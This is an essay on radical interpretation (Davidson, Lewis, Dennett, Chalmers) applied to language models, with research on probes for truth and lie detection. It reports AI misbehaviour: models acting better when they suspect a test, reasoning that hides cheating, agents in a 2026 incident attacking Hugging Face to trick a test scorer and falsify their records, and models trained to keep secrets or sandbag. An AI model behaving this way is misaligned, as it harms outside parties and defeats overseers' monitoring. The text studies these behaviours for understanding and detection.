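Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. Φ converts the result into a probability. If *A* has an average of 1 and *B* an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *A* about 84% of the time.

The larger models' choices fitted such utilities better, and fewer than 1% of their preferences among three outcomes were circular. That is impressively orderly, given how many of the Stanford students in Davidson's experiment had circular preferences about records. Some of the models' preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

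This result depended heavily on the method. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in the same year that GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality largely disappeared when the model could answer that neither option was better. The forced choices may have turned slight tendencies into what looked like firm values. The model was also choosing between descriptions, with no reason to expect that its answer would affect anything. Coherence doesn't rule out imitation, because a model that reliably reproduced the opinions of one kind of writer would also give coherent answers.

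Studies disagree about how much a question's wording affects a model's answers. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models the 62 statements of a popular political questionnaire. The models expressed different views when the researchers rephrased the questions, stopped requiring them to pick an option, or let them answer at length. Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang asked models some 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. An interpreter could therefore reasonably credit these models with stable tendencies on some subjects but not on others.

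Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment where they could choose what to read. The two often agreed, even when the researchers attached costs and rewards to the options, but agreement was stronger in some models than in others. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the same preference shows up in different kinds of behaviour. But trivial changes to the prompt altered the models' answers to questions about their own wellbeing.

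### Behaving well for an examiner

Choices are also misleading if the chooser acts differently because someone is watching. A driver who slows down when she sees a police car gives little evidence of how fast she likes to drive. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

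Recognising a test can also affect what a model does. After Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules secretly, its rate of secret rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be taking a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that suspecting a test made it behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to situations the model believes are real.

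Written reasoning was useful here because it revealed something the final answers did not. Many models now produce such reasoning before they reply, but it can leave out things that influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

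A model can follow a simple hint without writing out any reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that written reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard to do without it. Models could learn to hide what they were doing in such tasks, but only with a lot of help. Training can also make reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, and under strong pressure the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Newer models may differ from the ones in these studies, but an interpreter should still ask whether a model needed the reasoning for its task, and whether its developers had rewarded it for how the reasoning read.

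### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done and why. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning. The report describes the agents as people usually describe each other, by what they believed and wanted.

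The agents were taking a computer security test, and many had impossible tasks. They might have attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, or to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scoring program.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR therefore ranked the rival explanation second but did not rule it out. It adds that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want other agents' records for reasons other than finding a solution. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, also puts the scorer first in a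 summary with the same title.

The agents' other apparent beliefs support METR's conclusion. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so stolen answers would have been of little use. They had also found a way to produce the data that counted as proof of success, but they thought the scorer would check how they had got it and fail them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check. An interpreter who credited the agents only with true beliefs would struggle to explain what more they needed. In line with Grandy's principle of humanity, METR could make sense of their behaviour by ascribing to them an understandable mistake that they had drawn from a paper about the test.

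METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can review by hand. The researchers used AI agents to sort the motives into categories and did not have time to check this work carefully. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

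The researchers also couldn't experiment on the internal model behind the other 95% or so, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Pfungst discovered what Clever Hans was doing by changing what the questioner knew. A comparable experiment would convince some agents that nobody had ever solved their task. Agents that wanted answers should then lose interest in the attack, while those that wanted to trick the scorer should carry on.

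We have some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, and many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their reasoning. But an agent that does not try to disguise its reasoning can still leave out some of what influenced it. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of them may have joined because other agents asked them to, even if they wrote down other reasons.

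Most of the agents ran on the same model but differed in their main motive, so it makes more sense to ascribe these motives to individual agents than to the network. But METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped only to find something interesting to share. There may be no fact about whether such an agent mainly wanted to understand the scorer or to find a solution.

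## What does knowledge of the inside add to behaviour?

METR's researchers worked from what the agents wrote and did. Would a full record of the computations behind those words have settled the agents' motives? Lewis (1974) took up a similar question about a person in *Radical Interpretation*, a reply to Davidson's paper of the same name. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of the particles in his body, his physical history, and what depends causally on what. She knows nothing yet about his mind, and Lewis asked what she could conclude about it.

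She has to find three things: what Karl believes and wants, described in her own language; the same attitudes as he would express them in his; and the conditions under which his sentences are true. Lewis assumed that the physical facts determine all this as far as anything does, so two Karls alike in every physical fact could not differ in what they think. These facts include Karl's past, so Lewis could still allow that Swampman and Davidson have different thoughts.

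### Six constraints

The interpreter needs principles that connect the physical facts about a person to that person's attitudes. Lewis took his principles from common sense and refused to add scientific discoveries, because he thought they would no longer be about belief if he did. Suppose Karl sees a lion, shouts "Ionlay!" and climbs a tree.

| Constraint | What it requires | The lion |
|---|---|---|
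| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place | He has seen the lion, so he believes it is there |
| Rationalization | His attitudes give him good reasons for his movements | He wants to live, so he has a reason to climb |
| Truthfulness | He and his companions try to speak truly and expect it of each other | He wants not to shout "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present |
| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give the truth conditions of all his sentences | The rule for "ionlay" also works in longer sentences |
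| Manifestation | What he would say normally expresses what he believes | He would say "Ionlay!" if asked, unless he had a reason to hide it |
| Triangle | His attitudes are the same in either language | If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he believes both equally strongly |

Rationalization is easy to satisfy by itself. Elliott discusses Robert Williams's example of an agent who is always certain that the action she then takes is the only one available to her, so it is trivially her best option. Charity excludes this interpretation because nobody who had learned from ordinary experience would believe that.

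Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that any behaviour would confirm charity and rationalization, and that an interpreter who assumes Karl is like us overlooks how he differs. The first objection would be fair if the interpreter could give Karl any desire, but Lewis required Karl's desires to develop from values we share. That requirement makes the second objection harder to answer. Lewis admitted that training can change people's basic values, and might teach Karl to like raw eel, but he could only advise applying charity loosely.

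### Attitudes before language

Lewis compared three ways of using the constraints. In the first, which he based on Davidson's work, the interpreter uses the principle of charity to guess Karl's beliefs, and infers which sentences he accepts from what he is disposed to say. She then adjusts beliefs and meanings together until they fit. She uses the rest of his behaviour only after that, to work out his desires. If these suggest that he was being secretive, she repeats the process.

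Lewis was inclined to favour the second method, which settles attitudes before language. The interpreter first works out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and history, treating the sounds he makes like any other movements. She then looks for simple rules of meaning that make him and his companions truthful. His beliefs as expressed in his own language follow from these two results by the triangle principle.

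The third method is to consider every complete interpretation and keep whichever fits the six constraints best. Lewis thought falling back on this method would be no great defeat, since he was not offering a practical procedure.

Lewis objects that the first method leaves evidence unused. It makes no use of truthfulness, and it uses Karl's climbing the tree to help determine his desires but not his beliefs. Davidson's part of the problem might therefore have many solutions when the whole problem has only one. Another advantage of the second method is that its first step works for creatures without language, such as the dog barking up the oak. But many human beliefs, such as the belief that prices will rise more slowly next year, hardly show except in words. The second method requires the interpreter to identify these beliefs before she understands any words. She may not be able to, and Lewis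 said only that he hoped she could.

### Two perfect solutions

Lewis accepted that some questions about Karl have several right answers. Quine's examples convinced him that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not fix what the words in them mean. He also expected that sometimes no interpretation would satisfy every constraint and several compromises would be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If somebody proved that the known constraints allowed this, Lewis would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

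This is often the reasonable response, even though it looks like a way of never losing the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows an interpretation on which the woman with the umbrella wants to get wet and plans so badly that she stays dry. We are more certain that this interpretation is wrong than we are of any list of principles, so we should conclude that a list that allows it is too short. Lewis lengthened his own list by adding separate limits on which contents are reasonable.

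The policy is limited, though, because Lewis allowed only constraints that common sense already contains. Those constraints may not settle whether the woman's credence in rain is 0.31 or 0.32. Anyone who suspects that they will leave some questions unsettled has no reason to share Lewis's confidence.

### States with causes and effects

The interpreter knows all about Karl's brain, but the constraints in Lewis's 1974 paper give her little use for that knowledge. Charity draws on the evidence Karl has encountered, and rationalization draws on his movements. According to Elliott, Lewis later found the paper too behaviouristic and explained that he had granted too much common ground to Davidson. Lewis regarded beliefs and desires as inner states that cause behaviour, so he rejected any theory on which having them is just being disposed to behave in the ways we would expect of someone who has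 them.

Elliott reconstructs Lewis's mature solution in four steps. First, the interpreter writes down what common sense takes to be the typical causes and effects of each attitude. Second, she uses these roles to define all the attitudes together. Third, she looks for the physical states that play these roles in human beings generally. Fourth, she checks which of those states Karl, the person being interpreted, is in. The third and fourth steps require knowledge of the brain.

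In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis used a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, to explain why the third step is about human beings and not just Karl. In these machines, a certain physical state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, one of the places where the calculator holds numbers, because of its usual causes and effects. Suppose a faulty 58C is in the same state, but the state doesn't have its usual causes and effects in that machine. Nothing about this calculator by itself would lead anyone to say that the number was in the register. Lewis thought the number was still there, because the state normally has that role in 58Cs.

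In the same way, Karl might believe he is a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief. He need only be in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people. Elliott notes that Lewis had used this idea since 1966 to explain how a totally paralysed man can be in pain. The man does nothing that pain would explain, but he is in the state that makes other people wince.

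The obvious objection is that what Karl thinks now should not depend on what causes what in somebody else. Lewis took this objection seriously and presented his view as a compromise. Karl's states are inside him, but whether one of them is a belief or a desire depends partly on how it works in others of his kind. It may be unclear which kind he belongs to, and Lewis accepted that Karl's attitudes would then be indeterminate wherever the answer made a difference. This will seldom matter for a human being, but it could matter a great deal for an unfamiliar creature, which might be a faulty member of one kind or a normal member of another.

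### Writing in the brain

Even if the interpreter can look inside, she still has to recognise the states she finds there. Dennett asked whether she could in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1981). In his example, Sam, a reputable art critic, praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are bad and want to help his son, or his love may keep him from seeing their faults. If he would never admit to the first explanation, his behaviour will look the same either way. Dennett read the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe as holding that there is then nowhere else to look for an answer, but he thought most people would feel that Sam really has one belief and not the other. Perhaps a brain scientist could learn the brain's code from the beliefs Sam admits to and then read the one he hides.

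Dennett set six conditions for this to work. The code must have a grammar, or the scientist could read only sentences she had already matched with beliefs. Different sentences must differ physically, and some instrument must be able to detect the differences. What she reads must fit what we know of Sam's life and be mostly consistent. If she deciphered a code for the exact tension of his eye muscles, she would learn something about vision, but she would not have found his beliefs, because people don't have beliefs about that. Finally, she must find the mechanism that reads the writing and uses it to guide what Sam does.

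Dennett then imagined that the scientist could also write in the code. She rewires the brain of a man called Tom, an only child, to insert the belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom might be astonished at what he has just said and take it back, or he might insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Either way, he does not believe he has a brother.

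In Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*, Dennett describes a third possibility that a colleague pointed out to him. Tom might do what some patients with memory disorders do and invent an answer, such as that the brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. He would then have a belief about a brother, but only because his brain had produced many other beliefs to go with it.

People sometimes learn that they have a brother without learning his name, so someone can hold a belief with few details. But someone who learns this also stops thinking of himself as an only child and begins to wonder what else his parents have kept from him. The scientist made none of these changes in Tom. Dennett concluded that inserting one belief would mean inserting indefinitely many, not that it couldn't be done.

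Dennett also doubted that the brain had room for a sentence for each belief. Most people believe that New York is not on the moon, that salt is not green, that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, and endless other things of this kind. The brain could store a core of sentences and work out the rest when needed, but the mechanism that did this would need information about which sentences are relevant and what follows from them. If that information were also stored as sentences, a further mechanism would be needed to use them, and so on. Dennett concluded that the brain must hold at least some of its information in another form. For example, a child who adds correctly in either order has grasped that order makes no difference, although she may be unable to state or understand that principle.

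Dennett suspected that brain writing was incoherent, but he admitted he had no proof. His arguments count heavily against the idea that the brain stores a separate sentence for every belief. They don't affect Lewis's view, since Lewis thought that in common-sense psychology we give a causal role to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires and have no firm opinion on how the system divides into parts.

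### A chip with no secrets

Neuroscientists have only partial records of brains, so when they fail to find a belief, they can attribute the failure to missing data. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ruled out this explanation in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, which are tiny switches, and engineers understand it completely. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every switch at every moment and disable any one they chose. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour.

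Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what a patient can't do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording applied the same method to a simulated microprocessor that ran video games, disabling its transistors one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that aren't specific to any game, but a careless researcher might conclude from the test that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong.

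They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the spot the chip had just sent to the screen, as researchers look for neurons that respond to a certain sight. They found some, though these transistors were only very indirectly connected with brightness. Other methods did better. A statistical technique for finding patterns common to many transistors picked up the clock signal that keeps the chip's operations in step. But none of the methods would have led a researcher to the organisation an engineer would describe, in which transistors form logic gates, and gates form the units that add and store numbers.

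A chip is an imperfect model of a brain. Engineers design chips with little redundancy, so disabling one transistor can stop the whole chip from working, whereas neurons die all the time without much effect. As Dennett observed, nobody loses the idea of a grandmother because one cell has died. Methods that fail on the chip might therefore succeed on the brain. But the study shows that someone can know every physical fact about a system, and be able to intervene anywhere in it, without understanding how it works. An engineer can understand the chip because she knows what to look for, such as a part that adds. Someone looking for beliefs would need an equally good idea of what a belief does.

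### A log of thoughts

Chalmers wants to carry out Lewis's project for computing systems, where researchers can come close to having all the relevant facts. His long-term goal is thought logging, in which a program would take in the computational facts about a system, with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes as they changed. In his example, the log of a chess program shows the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A fuller log would also show which attitudes were the system's reasons for others, and which mechanisms were responsible for the attitudes.

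A system may have endlessly many beliefs, so Dennett's problem about storage arises again here. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given moment, or letting researchers search for the ones they care about. He does not assume that the system contains sentences of its own. The log describes the system, and it could be accurate even if the system had no separate part for each line.

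Some of what belongs in the log may lie outside the system. Lewis discussed Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard of a city called "Londres" and thinks it is pretty. We say he believes that London is pretty. But if he had lived elsewhere, with everything in his head the same, the city he had heard called "Londres" might have been Bristol. Lewis held that Pierre's belief, in the narrow sense that explains behaviour, is only that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty. Chalmers proposes something similar for computing systems. Where the surroundings are unknown, a log could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", with little loss in explaining what the system does.

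### Information and use

To write the log, a program would need a theory of what gives an inner state its content, and Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete one. Many existing theories rely on one or both of two rules. Under the information rule, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it regularly occurs with. Certain visual neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. Under the use rule, a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. If strengthening a state makes a system look for cats, that is some evidence that the state represents cats.

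The rules can give different results. Dennett cites a 1969 report of nerve signals in the locust that accurately encode the position of its wings. When researchers blocked the signals and substituted random ones, the insect flew just as well. The signals represent wing position by the information rule, because a scientist could read the position from them, but they represent nothing to the locust by the use rule, because it seemed to make no use of them.

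In other cases, the two rules assign different contents. A household robot might have an inner signal that comes on when its light sensor darkens. The signal directly causes the robot to bring in the washing and shut the windows. Its owner keeps a record for 100 days, and during that time the sky is dark whenever it rains.

| | Days | Dark sky | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on | 40 | 38 | 24 |
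| Signal off | 60 | 2 | 1 |

The signal matches the darkness of the sky on 96 days, since it is on for 38 dark days and off for 58 days that weren't dark. It matches rain on only 83 days, so under the information rule it represents a dark sky. Under the use rule it represents rain, because darkness doesn't harm washing and the robot's behaviour makes sense only if rain is coming. On 14 days the signal was on and the sky was dark, but no rain fell. Under the information rule, the robot was right about the sky on those days but did some pointless work, while under the use rule it was wrong about the weather.

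The information rule may not give a single answer. Some philosophers apply it to the conditions in which a system learned or evolved. If the makers had trained the robot in a town where every dark sky brought rain, the signal would have matched rain and darkness equally well there. Chalmers reports that theories increasingly combine the rules, because information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use alone often leaves several answers open.

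Elliott explains that Lewis's account already required an experience of something round to have both the right causes and the right effects. The robot's signal has the causes of one state and the effects of another. Since there is nothing else inside the robot to consider, there may be no fact about which state the signal is.

We could work out what the signal represents if the robot were more complicated. Suppose it also receives weather forecasts and learns to leave the washing out when the forecast is dry, however dark the sky. Its behaviour is the same whether the signal represents rain or a dark sky. But if a dry forecast switches the signal off, the signal probably represents rain. If the signal stays on and some later step stops the robot from fetching the washing, it is better to say that the robot has noticed the dark sky and does not expect rain.

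## What have attempts to find beliefs and goals inside language models shown?

A language model computes thousands of activations for every word at each of its layers, whereas the household robot's owner had only one inner signal to track. Researchers who want to know whether a model takes a sentence to be true therefore usually train a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to recover the answer from the activations.

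### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a typical method. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. At each of the model's 32 layers, they recorded the 4,096 activations at the final full stop, by which point the model can have gathered information from the whole sentence. The probe then computes

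P(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

where *h* is the list of activations, after subtracting their averages, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probe's answers match the labels on 70% of the sentences, and the researchers test it on the other 30%. One can picture *w* as a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers who find one that works call it a truth direction.

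If the probe does well, the activations carry information from which a simple formula can recover the labels. The model may not use that information, just as the locust did not use the signals about its wings. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with truth in the test sentences, such as how often "Paris" and "France" appear together in ordinary writing. A more complicated probe might compute the answer itself, from activations that hold little more than the words of the sentence.

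### A board inside a network

Researchers used the board game Othello to test these possibilities. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line and flip it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games, written only as lists of the squares played. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of them from the training set, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

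Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum like the one above, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one extra step of computation was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. It was wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network, so the extra step alone could not explain its accuracy on the trained one.

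To test whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network finish its computation. If the network's predictions depend on the board, they should shift to the moves that are legal on the altered one. In 1,000 such cases, the new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, while the original predictions would have contained 2.68. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have learned the legal moves by copying games. The average there was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

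Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent. Suppose it has a number for each square that is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours". A positive number then means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weight on that number can recover the colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for colours. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to its activations.

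The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. A researcher who had used linear probes to look only for black and white would have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

The board also does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it probably has more than one way of finding legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, with up to 99%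 accuracy on a test that used no labelled examples.

These experiments refute the argument that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence cannot represent what the sequence is about. But the researchers knew exactly what an Othello board looks like and which moves each board allows, and they have no comparable knowledge to guide them in finding what a model believes about cities, medicines or its user.

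### When would an inner state be a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for counting a representation inside a language model as belief-like. They thought Ramsey's method of measuring belief by bets would not work on a language model, because the model cannot collect its winnings and might not care about money if it could. However, researchers can see and change everything inside the model.

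| Condition | What it requires | Why a belief should meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | True beliefs should help to explain the model's success |
| Coherence | It fits together across negations, combinations and rewordings | Otherwise it is unclear what the model believes |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for different subjects | Researchers can then read beliefs they could not check in advance |
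| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces its output | Beliefs guide what a believer does |

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The accuracy condition is close to Davidson's principle of charity. Lewis would have required only that the beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein think it is too hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet.

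Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs, because researchers can only test it on sentences with settled answers. Most of the true ones are also easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners, so the probe could have found one of those properties instead of truth. Coherence can be tested even when nobody knows the answer. For example, we don't know whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model should not give a high probability to both "even" and "odd". Coherence isn't enough either, because what is true in some imaginary world is just as coherent as what is true in ours.

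To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. In their example, the model recommends the umbrella, and researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation.

### The trouble with "not"

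In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false sentences with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Penguins can fly" but not negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which looked for coherence instead of accuracy, also failed on negations, so none of these probes had found the model's view of what is true.

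Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark replied with more careful sets of sentences and with interventions. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, and altered the activations that seemed to represent its truth. This changed the probabilities the model gave to the answers "True" and "False", which is good evidence that the model uses those activations for that task. But they also found that the truth direction could differ between affirmative and negated sentences about the same cities.

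Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained this in 2024 with two directions. Let *τ* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

average + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

where *t*_G is a general truth direction and *t*_P is one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Among affirmative sentences, true and false ones differ along *t*_G + *t*_P, so a probe trained on those alone will learn that direction. Among negated sentences they differ along *t*_G − *t*_P. The probe's score for a true negated sentence will therefore exceed its score for a false one by

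2(*t*_G − *t*_P) · (*t*_G + *t*_P) = 2(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²).

If *t*_G is the longer vector, the probe also works on negated sentences. If the two vectors are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if *t*_P is longer, it labels true negated sentences false and false ones true.

Poulis and colleagues found all three situations in one model. At layer 7, *t*_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t*_G for about 10%, and a probe trained on affirmative sentences ranked nearly every false negated sentence above the true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions accounted for about a third each. In the middle layers, *t*_G accounted for the larger share, and the probe worked on negated sentences too. They concluded that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the computation. One natural explanation is that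 the model first detects that Paris and Australia don't go together and only later processes the "not".

### How general is the truth direction?

The same study tested harder sentences, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on such lists, so the activations did carry some information about the answer, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

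The direction also depended on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple sentence about a city, the truth direction in the middle layers was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

These are failures of uniformity, but they are limited evidence about belief. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the hard questions, and we shouldn't expect a model to have an accurate belief about a sum it can't do. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by Yuntai Bao and colleagues, reports that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. In those models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations and on short answers to questions. The paper did not test whether the models used those directions.

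The evidence that language models have beliefs about simple facts is fairly good by the four conditions. Probes find states in the later layers that accurately track truth, even in negated sentences, and editing these states can change a model's verdicts. There is much weaker evidence for a single general state of taking something to be true that a probe could read on any subject. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a better method might still find uniformity across subjects, for instance by predicting which layer to read for each kind of sentence.

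### Moving the Space Needle

Editing a model's weights raises a different problem about coherence. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and two colleagues developed a way to change a single fact that a model had learned. For example, they could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to differently worded questions about the tower. But each edit worked in only one direction. They found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

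This is a real version of Dennett's story about Tom and the older brother in Cleveland. A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would expect to see it there. If an edited model places the tower in Rome but omits it when listing the sights of Rome, it seems to have acquired a habit of completing certain sentences rather than the belief. However, the result is mainly evidence about this way of editing. The model might have formed a more connected belief if it had been given a news report that the tower had moved.

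### Catching a model in a lie

If probes can read beliefs, they should detect when a model says something it believes to be false. Several early studies reported that they could. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) doubted these results in *Did you lie?* because the models in many such tests may not have been lying. A model that has learned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex.

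Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models to have secrets and checked that they had them. One type of model treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*. These models, and similar ones trained to treat every user as a man, made the intended assumption in 60% to 78% of new situations, depending on the underlying model. By contrast, an older model meant to treat its user as a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues also trained a type of model that deliberately did badly on mathematics problems in English, and it mentioned doing so in its reasoning on 94% of new problems.

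The researchers tested four lie detectors, each on models prompted to lie and on the models trained to keep secrets. The scores are medians of balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector labels correctly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to keep a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
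| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model that reads its written reasoning | not given as a median | 0.82 |

The result for written reasoning is good partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret. The probe on the model's answer is a little better than its score of 0.52 suggests. It ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but its threshold for calling something a lie was in the wrong place. The probe that used "did you lie?" scored 0.85 when the researchers gave a model the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it in, so training seems to have made the lie harder to find with this probe.

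Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Even on models told to lie, their best probe on GLM 5.1, a more capable model, reached only 0.91. If such a probe caught 91% of lies and wrongly flagged 9% of honest answers, and one answer in a hundred were a lie, only about 9% of the answers it flagged would be lies. It could still be useful for choosing which answers to investigate. More encouragingly, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models across 31 models told to lie.

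The study also acknowledges a circularity. Testing a lie detector requires already knowing what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a kind of lie detection. The researchers relied on written reasoning and on behaviour such as the French translations. A model that kept its secret out of both, which is the kind one would most like to catch, would not have qualified for the test.

### Goals and plans

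Researchers know much less about inner states that might be desires. They can train a truth probe because they have thousands of sentences they know to be true or false, but nobody has a list of things a model is known to want. A state that represents an outcome is not necessarily a desire for it, since Chalmers's distinction between believing something and having it as a goal applies here too. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise think the evidence that models represent the world is stronger than the evidence that they have desires.

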